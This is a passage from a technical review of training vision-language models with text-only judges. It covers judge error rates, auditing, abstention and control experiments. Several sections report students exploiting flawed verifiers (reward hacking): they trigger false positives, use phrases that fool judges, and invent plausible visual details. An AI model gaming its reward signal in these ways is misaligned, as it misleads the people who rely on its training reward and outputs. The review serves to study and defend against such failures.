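If a pair is easy for the text-only model, with a loss of 0.1 against 0.3 for the model with the image, the weight is 0.25. If the wording misleads the text-only model and its loss is 1.2, the weight is 0.8. Training thus concentrates on the pairs that require the image. Accuracy rose from 68.1 to 78.5 percent on unfamiliar data and fell by 1.2 points on familiar data. The reward model that had lowered the MM-Vet score now raised it to 44.5. The method could help developers who want a judge that uses the image, but it can't help if the judge never receives the image.

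The student can also learn to rely on text instead of images, even if every reward is correct. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) trained one model on images alone and another on the same images with captions that contained the answers. Both earned nearly all of the available reward. In a test with images only, the first had improved by 0.323 and the second by 0.120, so the second had learned less about using images, which could not be seen from the training reward.

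In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) measured when such a shortcut forms. Xu trained Qwen3-VL-8B to answer questions about videos, rewarding correct answers, and regularly tested how often the model's answer stayed the same when the frames were shuffled. The share of unchanged answers rose from about 75 to 91 percent between steps 16 and 24, and a second run with a different random seed gave almost the same curve. In this case, the verifier made no errors about the answers, but it could not detect whether the model had followed the video.

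### Do the errors grow over repeated rounds?

Adhikari and Lapata ran their process once, using traces that were fixed before finetuning began. The students could therefore learn the judge's errors, but those errors could not grow in response to the students. Repeating the process might help or hurt.

Suppose the student exactly reproduces the mix of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the judge then rules on the student's new answers. Each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by *t*/*f*, where *t* and *f* are the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts. With *t* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.4, the share of right answers rises from 50 percent to 64, 75 and then 84 percent over three rounds, even though the judge does not improve. If *f* rises to 0.8, the share of right answers falls each round. The outcome therefore depends on whether *t* and *f* stay the same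 as the student changes.

In reinforcement learning, the judge's errors often become more frequent during training, because the student keeps producing more of whatever the judge overrates. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, *f* climbed to nearly 1. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar trend with a weak judge that checked medical answers against a list of criteria. Of the criteria that the judge marked as newly satisfied, the share that the student had not actually satisfied grew from 39 to 65 percent during training. There was no such trend with a stronger judge.

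Errors can also grow when a model supplies its own labels. In one run that the survey covers, training rewarded outputs that matched the majority of the student's own answers. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 percent within 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

False positives can remain stable if the student doesn't learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi report that incomplete unit tests for Python programs inflated the training reward without changing accuracy on new problems, and that false positives didn't increase over 800 steps. A text-only judge seems easier to exploit than a unit test, because inventing a plausible visual detail is easier than writing an incorrect program that passes.

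A judge can also become less reliable even when the student isn't exploiting it, because a better student makes mistakes that are harder to spot. In an experiment from the survey that didn't use reinforcement learning, a verifier went from rejecting 68 percent of wrong answers to rejecting 17 percent as the model writing them got stronger, so *f* in the formula rose from 0.32 to 0.83.

### Auditing the judge

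Developers can estimate *t* and *f* by giving the judge answers to questions whose correct answers they know. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and true rates of 0.7 and 0.4, the standard error of the gap is about 0.07, which is small enough to show that a gap of 0.3 is positive. A gap of 0.1 would require at least 180 answers of each kind, and more for a comfortable margin. Either test requires much less labelling than a whole training set.

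An average can hide a category in which the judge favors wrong answers. Suppose half the questions are about arithmetic, with t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, and half are about colours, with t = 0.5 and f = 0.6. The overall gap is 0.25, well above zero, but training would make the student worse at colours. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) therefore audits verifiers by category, using edits with a known effect. A verifier that rejects a correct answer after an edit that preserves its meaning has certainly made a false negative, and one that accepts it after an edit that changes its meaning has certainly made a false positive. For a text-only judge, one could change an umbrella's colour throughout a debater's account. The judge would be unlikely to detect the change, so the test would directly measure its inability to catch errors on such questions.

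Developers who know the judge's error rates can correct the training for them. The corrections that Gupta and Joshi review added between 1.2 and 6.7 points with real verifiers. But these corrections assume that errors depend only on whether an answer is right. Even with the true error rates, one of them failed on wrong labels taken from a model's own mistakes, which is the kind of error that debate verdicts contain.

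Developers also need to repeat the audit on the student's latest outputs. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained two reward models that tied on a standard benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucinations. Retraining a reward model on the student's own outputs, with labels from a verifier, reduced hallucination in captions by 5.1 points. The retrained model scored lower on every reward benchmark, so a developer choosing a judge by those scores would have rejected it.

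A judge can still have other weaknesses after one is repaired. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers finetuned a judge on phrases that had fooled it. Mean false positives per run fell from 655 to 42, and the repair prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it. A new search still found phrases that fooled the repaired judges 9 to 31 percent of the time.

### Abstaining and combining judges

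A judge that withholds uncertain verdicts supplies fewer labels but can make fewer mistakes. *When Are Finite-Sample Certificates Non-Vacuous for Verifier-Guided RLVR?* (2026) compared a method that does this, RC-VAPO, with a correction for known error rates:

| Type of verifier error | Method | Student's accuracy (%) | Errors among verdicts used (%) | Share of verdicts used (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
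| Mostly false positives | Correction | 71.8 | 10.3 | 86 |
| Mostly false positives | Abstaining | 73.8 | 7.4 | 40 |
| Two verifiers with shared errors | Correction | 71.3 | 10.9 | 80 |
| Two verifiers with shared errors | Abstaining | 72.9 | 7.9 | 37 |

Abstaining gained about two points even though it discarded more than half of the verdicts. This fits the consultancy results, where training on twice as many but less accurate traces produced worse students and large losses on MathVista. But abstaining works only if the judge's confidence is lower when it is wrong, and a text-only judge may have high confidence in a coherent account of an object that does not exist. Adhikari and Lapata's data includes several debates on the same question, so they could also have dropped questions with contradictory verdicts, but they did not try this.

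Combining judges helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose half of the answers are right (p = 0.5), and two judges each accept 70 percent of right answers (t = 0.7) and 40 percent of wrong ones (f = 0.4). With one judge, 64 percent of accepted answers are right. If an answer needs the approval of both judges and their errors are independent, they accept 49 percent of right answers and 16 percent of wrong ones, which raises the share to 75 percent. If they always make the same mistakes, the share stays at 64 percent.

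Real judges tend to make the same errors, so adding more of them helps less than their number suggests. By one estimate in Gupta and Joshi's survey, nine leading models used as judges provide only about as much information as two independent ones. Methods that account for shared errors had mixed success in evaluation, and nobody had tested them in reinforcement learning. Text-only judges would also share their most important weakness, which is that they cannot see the image.

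Adding judges that see the image doesn't always fix the problem either. In *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?* (2025), Video-LLaVA gave nearly every candidate model a score close to 4 in almost every category. For a judge like that, *t* and *f* are nearly equal, and averaging its scores with a better judge's adds little.

Combining weak supervisors has worked better when each one made up for the others' weaknesses. Agrawal and colleagues train weak language models one after another, focusing each one's training on the parts of the training answers that earlier models got wrong. They then combine the models' predictions to label harder questions. Student models trained on these labels improved by up to 3.2 percent. The method requires correct answers for the easier questions, and its supervisors worked only with text.

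### Checking claims against the image

The most direct safeguard is for a model that can see the image to check what the text-only judge has accepted. Yao and colleagues conclude from their reward-hacking experiments that this helps only if the check is reliable. Their keyword check increased exploitation, while a vision-language model that checked the meaning of the claims reduced it. These results aren't directly comparable, because they used the keyword check on the refusal task and the model on questions about charts. The model was also Qwen3-VL-235B, which they used as an evaluator elsewhere in the study. It is far larger than any of the students, so the result doesn't show that a weak judge could do the checking. As with critics in text-only debates, the check helps only if the checker has information the judge lacks.

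Xu added a penalty for correct answers that stayed the same when the video's frames were in random order. The penalty lowered the share of unchanged answers to 60 percent when it was applied before the shortcut had formed, but the same number of steps afterwards left the share between 78 and 88 percent. Xu tested only one model and one type of penalty, but the result suggests that developers should build such checks in from the start.

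The standard penalty also rewarded wrong answers more than correct ones on any question that a viewer can answer from frames in any order. A correct answer in the right format earned 1 point, but the penalty took that point away if the answer had not changed. A wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1. Accuracy fell from 82 to 61 percent with this penalty and to 55 percent with one twice as large. Xu attributes the fall to the student losing answers it had been guessing without watching, but some of it may come from rewarding wrong answers.

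Occasional access to correct answers is the best-tested alternative. Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect verifier in one step out of ten was enough to restore most of the lost progress when the flaw had caused a plateau, but they needed it in every second step when the flaw had caused a collapse. In most cases the students kept triggering the flaw but learned to combine the trigger with correct working. The flawed verifier then accepted all their answers, so they learned only from the steps that used the perfect one.

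Which questions receive correct answers can matter as much as how many do. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, a student trained on its own majority answers avoided collapse when researchers obtained correct labels for a targeted 20 percent of the problems, but not when they chose the same number at random. For a text-only judge, the obvious targets are disputes about what is in the image, because it has the least evidence for settling them.

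## What explains the gains on reasoning benchmarks

Adhikari and Lapata credit the judge's verdicts for their students' improvement, but the explanations the students trained on contain more than verdicts. Each one is also an example of written reasoning in a fixed format, by a language model that probably reasons better than the students do. In addition, some benchmark questions don't require the image. Any of these could raise scores even if the verdicts were worthless, and each can be tested with a control experiment:

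| Possible cause of the gain | Control | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|
| The verdicts pick better answers | Replace the verdicts with random ones | Not with images, though there are related tests in text |
| The student learns to write out its reasoning | Train it on its own reasoning, right or wrong | Only with the wrong answers removed |
| The student learns the answer format | Train it on a few hundred formatted examples | Yes, on a different student |
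| The student absorbs skill from a better reasoner | Train it on that model's text, without judgments about images | Yes, with a different teacher |
| The questions can be answered without the image | Remove the images in testing or in training | Yes, but not for students trained on verdicts |

### Random verdicts

The most direct test would be to flip a coin for each of the 8,659 debates, have the same language model write an explanation for whichever answer the coin picks, and finetune on the results. If the students improved just as much, the verdicts could not be the cause. Adhikari and Lapata don't report such a run. Their closest comparison is with consultancy, whose verdicts were right about 53 percent of the time, against 59 percent for debate. The debate students scored higher on average, by 5.6 points in the May version of the paper, with two students, and by 4.1 points in the November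 version, with four.

Research on text-only models suggests that six more correct traces in every hundred can't account for a lead of that size. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) finetuned a language model only on traces that ended in a wrong answer. The model averaged 63.1 percent, 3.2 points less than when finetuned on correct traces. If the effect is proportional to the share of correct traces, six more per hundred would add about 0.2 points. Corrupting 70 percent of the digits in the traces lowered the score by only 4.3 points, whereas deleting, inserting or shuffling steps lowered it far more.

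Other experiments had similar results. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), a student with 14 billion parameters learned from a teacher half its size. The student scored 53.5 percent after training on the teacher's correct traces, 50.3 percent after training on the incorrect ones and 50.0 percent after training on all of them. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) found that training on correct and incorrect traces about science questions led to similar improvements, even on mathematics.

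These results show that improvement after training is weak evidence that the labels were right, but they may not carry over to images. A mathematical trace with a wrong answer can still contain many sound steps, whereas a trace that describes an umbrella when the image has none teaches the student to describe objects that aren't there.

In reinforcement learning, the effect of a worthless signal also depends partly on the model that receives it. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on the discovery that Qwen2.5-Math improves substantially even when its rewards are random or wrong, and attributes this to shortcuts through memorised material. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2 produced different results after training on identical outputs with identical random rewards. A control with random verdicts would therefore have to be run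 on each student model.

### Answer format and written reasoning

In *Improve Vision Language Model Chain-of-thought Reasoning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a student on known correct answers, which gives a standard for a weaker judge to match. The student, LLaVA-Reasoner, is an eight-billion-parameter LLaVA model. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning from each image, question and reference answer. The team discarded cases where GPT-4o's answer differed from the reference, which left 193,000 reasoning traces from nine datasets.

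They also trained a version on just 450 examples of written reasoning and 450 short answers, to teach it the format and little else. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Training | MathVista, with written reasoning | Eight benchmarks, with written reasoning | Eight benchmarks, short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 49.1 | 65.6 |
| Format examples only | 40.3 | 62.7 | 65.5 |
| Format examples and 193,000 short answers | 38.6 | 65.6 | 71.1 |
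| Format examples and GPT-4o's traces | 49.2 | 73.2 | 69.7 |
| Traces and short answers | 50.6 | 74.4 | 72.8 |
| The same, then preference training | 52.1 | 75.3 | 73.0 |

Format training on a few hundred examples raised the model's MathVista score by 15 points. Before this training, the model often refused to answer or gave its answer before its explanation, so the higher score does not necessarily reflect better reasoning. On one bar-chart question, the format-trained model followed the instructions but was right in only 3 of 32 attempts.

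Answer format could therefore explain a gain as large as LLaVA-1.5's 10.7 points on MathVista in Adhikari and Lapata's experiment. Before finetuning, LLaVA-1.5 scored 33.7 percent, and guessing on MathVista's multiple-choice questions gives about 33.2 percent, according to *Same Reward, Different Skills*. The model may have been guessing or failing to give a usable answer. Counting the unusable answers before and after finetuning would help show which.

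Written reasoning also had an effect beyond format. GPT-4o's traces added another 8.9 points on MathVista, while the same number of short answers lowered the score by 1.7. Preference training on the student's own right and wrong answers, sorted with the answer key, then added 1.5. These gains would be hard to match with a weaker judge, because GPT-4o had both the image and the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues also had training data matching seven of their eight test sets, though not MathVista.

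On MMMU, which had no matching training data, the standard is much lower. LLaVA-Reasoner scored 42.6 percent with written reasoning after all its training, but the original model had already scored 42.8 percent with short answers. The four students in the November version of Adhikari and Lapata's paper gained 3.0 to 6.6 points on MMMU from debate traces. These gains would be more convincing if they were measured against each untrained student's score with the answer style that suited it best.

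Zhang and colleagues tested whether a student model can learn from its own reasoning. They took a version trained mainly on short answers, had it write 32 reasoning traces per question, and kept up to three that reached the correct answer. Training on the resulting 260,000 traces raised its score with written reasoning from 38.6 to 42.0 percent on MathVista and from 71.8 to 77.9 percent on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs, its score fell from 63.6 to 25.1 percent. No stronger model wrote these traces, so the gains came from practice at writing out reasoning, from the selection of correct answers, or from both. Training on an unfiltered sample would have separated these two effects, but they don't report that experiment.

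Writing out reasoning does not always help. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, cut off models' reasoning at different points and had them answer from what they had written so far. On MathVerse, a set of math problems with diagrams, models trained specifically to reason became steadily more accurate as they kept more of their reasoning. The accuracy of ordinary instruction-tuned models changed little, and most models settled on their final answer within the first few steps. A student model that learns to write longer answers may therefore only be justifying an early guess.

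### VOLD: a text-only teacher that judges no images

The students may also have learned to reason from the judge's text, regardless of its verdicts about the images. *VOLD* (Bousselham, Kuehne and Schmid, 2025) showed that such transfer is possible. Its teacher, Qwen3-8B, is text-only like Adhikari and Lapata's judge, but gives no verdicts about images. Its student, Qwen2.5-VL with three billion parameters, learned from training data that contained no images.

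Training has two stages:

1. The teacher writes reasoning traces for problems in mathematics, programming and science, and the student imitates them for 4,000 steps. Bousselham and colleagues don't check the answers, because this stage is only meant to make the student write enough like the teacher for the second stage to work.
2. The student attempts mathematical problems in text and earns a reward *r* of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The teacher processes the student's attempt and gives its own probabilities for every next token.

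The loss in the second stage is

L = L_GRPO + β (1 − r) Σₜ Dₜ

averaged over the student's attempts. L_GRPO is the loss for group relative policy optimization, Dₜ measures how far the student's probabilities for token *t* are from the teacher's, and β sets the weight of the teacher's guidance. The factor 1 − r turns this guidance off when the answer is correct, so the student can keep solutions that work even if the teacher would have written something else. The visual encoder stays frozen throughout.

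Bousselham and colleagues tested the student on questions with images. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Student | MMMU-Pro | MathVista | MathVision | MMStar | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.1 | 61.2 | 21.9 | 55.9 | 37.9 |
| First stage only | 25.8 | 55.1 | 18.6 | 49.7 | 33.7 |
| Both stages, without the teacher's guidance in the second | 29.7 | 58.4 | 24.0 | 50.5 | 39.1 |
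| VOLD | 32.0 | 61.9 | 28.0 | 55.2 | 42.8 |

VOLD gained 4.9 points on average and outperformed two models that started from the same student and trained on images. One of those models did better on MathVista, but it had trained on part of that benchmark. A vision-language model can evidently improve at visual reasoning by learning from a text-only model that never judges a statement about an image, so Adhikari and Lapata's results alone can't show that their judge's verdicts caused the gains.

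However, VOLD's first stage, the part most like Adhikari and Lapata's finetuning, lowered all eight scores. Bousselham and colleagues attribute this to unchecked traces with wrong answers. When they used DeepSeek-R1 traces that all led to correct answers, the average fell by only about one point. This supports their explanation, although those traces also came from a different model. Length may matter too. VOLD's traces run to as many as 8,192 tokens. Shorter traces helped in LLaVA-Reasoner, where GPT-4o's were mostly around 100 tokens, and in Adhikari and Lapata's work, where the average was close to that.

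VOLD's gains came from the second stage, which requires text problems with known answers. These are much easier to obtain than image problems with known answers, but unlike Adhikari and Lapata's method, VOLD still depends on an outside source of truth.

*VOLD* also compares teachers of different sizes in the second stage. The student averaged 41.9 percent with a four-billion-parameter teacher, less than a point below its average with an eight-billion-parameter teacher, and a 14-billion-parameter teacher brought no further gain. Using a small judge in a debate experiment would therefore not rule out distillation, because a small language model can still reason better than the student. To rule it out, the judge would have to be worse than the student at text-only problems.

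The student got worse at perception after training on text. On MMStar, its perception score fell from 58.4 to 54.4 percent, while its reasoning score rose from 53.5 to 55.9. On MME, its perception score fell by 34 points from 1,564, and its reasoning score rose by 144 from 594. Bousselham and colleagues don't think the lack of images in training caused the drop, because VLAA-Thinker, which was trained on images, lost even more on MMStar's perception questions. VOLD did score better than the untrained student on a hallucination test, 49.8 against 46.3.

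Absorbed reasoning skill is therefore unlikely to explain all of Adhikari and Lapata's gains. In the November version of their paper, debate traces raised the four students' scores on MME, which mostly tests perception, by 4.5 to 10.8 points. Adhikari and Lapata report only total MME scores, without separate scores for perception and cognition, so we can't tell whether the pattern matches VOLD's.

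Another study found a similar trade-off. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Do we Really Need Visual Instructions?*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on text instructions and image captions, without examples of tasks that combine the two. It beat LLaVA-OneVision on MathVision (24.0 to 18.1 percent) and MathVerse (34.8 to 31.0), but lost on MathVista (49.2 to 58.3). The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

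If the debate students had become better reasoners in general, they should also have improved on problems without images. Better visual reasoning doesn't guarantee that improvement. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025), which introduced Vision-SR1, reports that reinforcement learning on visual questions lowered its students' scores on two text-only mathematics benchmarks.

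### Questions that don't need the image

A student that gets better at working with text will also do better on visual benchmarks whose questions partly reveal the answer. To prevent this in MMMU, *MMMU-Pro* had four text-only models answer each question ten times and removed the questions that at least three models got right more than five times. It then added more answer options, written by GPT-4o and checked by people. The final set has 1,730 questions. VOLD's 4.9-point gain on MMMU-Pro is from a version that puts the question in the image, so the gain can't come from questions the model received as text.

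*Same Reward, Different Skills* measured how much of its accuracy the untrained three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL keeps without the image. Because a model can score well on multiple-choice questions by guessing, the study subtracts the chance level:

share kept = (accuracy without image − chance) ÷ (accuracy with image − chance)

| Questions | With image (%) | Without image (%) | Chance (%) | Share kept |
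|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse, multiple-choice | 46.5 | 39.4 | 26.0 | 66% |
| MMMU, multiple-choice | 50.6 | 41.3 | 26.3 | 62% |
| MathVista, multiple-choice | 72.5 | 51.2 | 33.2 | 46% |
| MathVista, free-form | 50.4 | 11.5 | 0 | 23% |
| MMStar | 55.4 | 26.1 | 26.9 | none |

Adhikari and Lapata left out MathVista's free-form questions and kept the multiple-choice ones, which depend less on the image. On almost the same multiple-choice questions, this small model scored 51.2 percent without images, while their LLaVA-1.5 scored 44.4 percent with images, even after training on debate traces. On MMMU, the scores were 41.3 and 36.6 percent. LLaVA-1.5 could have made all of its gains on these two benchmarks by using the text better.

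MMStar is a stricter test because without the image the model does no better than chance. VOLD's score on it fell from 55.9 to 55.2 percent.

### Training with the images removed

Even a gain that disappears when the test images are removed doesn't have to come from learning about images. *Same Reward, Different Skills* trained the same small model with reinforcement learning on geometry problems, replacing the training images in some runs. The model then took a test with the real images, on which it had scored 17.5 percent before training:

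| Image during training | Gain on the test (points) |
|---|---|
| Real image | 23.8 |
| Caption in place of the image | 17.1 |
| None | 13.7 |
| Plain gray canvas | 12.5 |

Training without any visual information produced more than half of the full gain. When the researchers also removed the test images, none of the models gained more than five points. The models needed the images to answer, but training without images had taught them most of what helped. Learning the answer format can't fully explain this, because training without images still produced just over half of the gain on questions where the untrained model already gave a usable answer.

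Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeePhys Pro*, found the same effect in physics. They masked every training image, which made the problems unsolvable, and the model still improved on problems with images. Further tests in which they deleted text suggest that the model had learned from clues in the wording and regularities in the dataset.

The corresponding control for a text-only judge would be to finetune the students on the debate traces with gray canvases in place of the images. If they improved about as much as they do with the real images, they would have learned little from the match between the traces and the images. Neither Adhikari and Lapata nor the other studies of text-only judges discussed here report this control.

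Even a student trained with real images can improve on a benchmark while its visual skill declines. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, a longer run of 400 steps raised the student's accuracy on the geometry problems from 17.5 to about 44 percent, but its accuracy at locating a named point in a plot and reading the point's coordinate fell from 45.5 to about 41 percent.

### Larger models and current scores

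The student models in these experiments mostly have between three and eight billion parameters and date from 2024 and 2025. None of the studies discussed here finetunes a much larger vision-language model on a text-only judge's verdicts, and none reports MMMU or MathVista scores for the leading models of late 2026. The October 2026 figures in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, including 68.2 percent on MathVista for the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, are for older, small models. Studies of larger models often use other benchmarks.

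Reliance on text does not seem to disappear as models get larger. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, training on gray canvases produced 52 percent of the full gain for the three-billion-parameter model and 78 percent for the seven-billion-parameter one, though the larger model's figure comes from a single pair of runs. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models on six benchmarks, including MMMU-Pro. Without the images, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy on average. That figure includes lucky guesses, so it overstates how much they could work out from the text. The models usually described an image anyway, without mentioning that it was missing.

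Asadi and colleagues also finetuned a text-only model with three billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays, without showing it the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading models they tested, and it beat radiologists by more than ten percent on average. It had learned patterns in how the questions were written. Adhikari and Lapata test each student on a benchmark it hasn't trained on, which reduces the risk that such patterns explain its gains.

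Sánchez Villegas and colleagues tested 18 vision-language models with up to 38 billion parameters on problems presented entirely in the image, then added a misleading hint in text. The hints consistently influenced the models. Models trained to reason mentioned the hint more often, but their long explanations could still seem to be based on the image when the answer came from the hint. An explanation that refers to visual details is therefore poor evidence that a student has learned to use them.

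Xiang and colleagues wrote 1,000 physics problems in four versions that gradually move information from the text into the image. The first is text only, and the last is a single image containing the diagram and the handwritten question. Average accuracy across 15 models fell from 49.2 percent on the first to 35.8 percent on the last. GPT-5.4 fell from 67.4 to 53.0 and Claude Opus 4.7 from 74.0 to 46.5, while high-school students did about equally well on both. The largest average drop, 7.4 points, came when labels and quantities moved into the diagram. A model then had to read each value and match it to the right object, and better reasoning in text won't correct a value that the student has misread.
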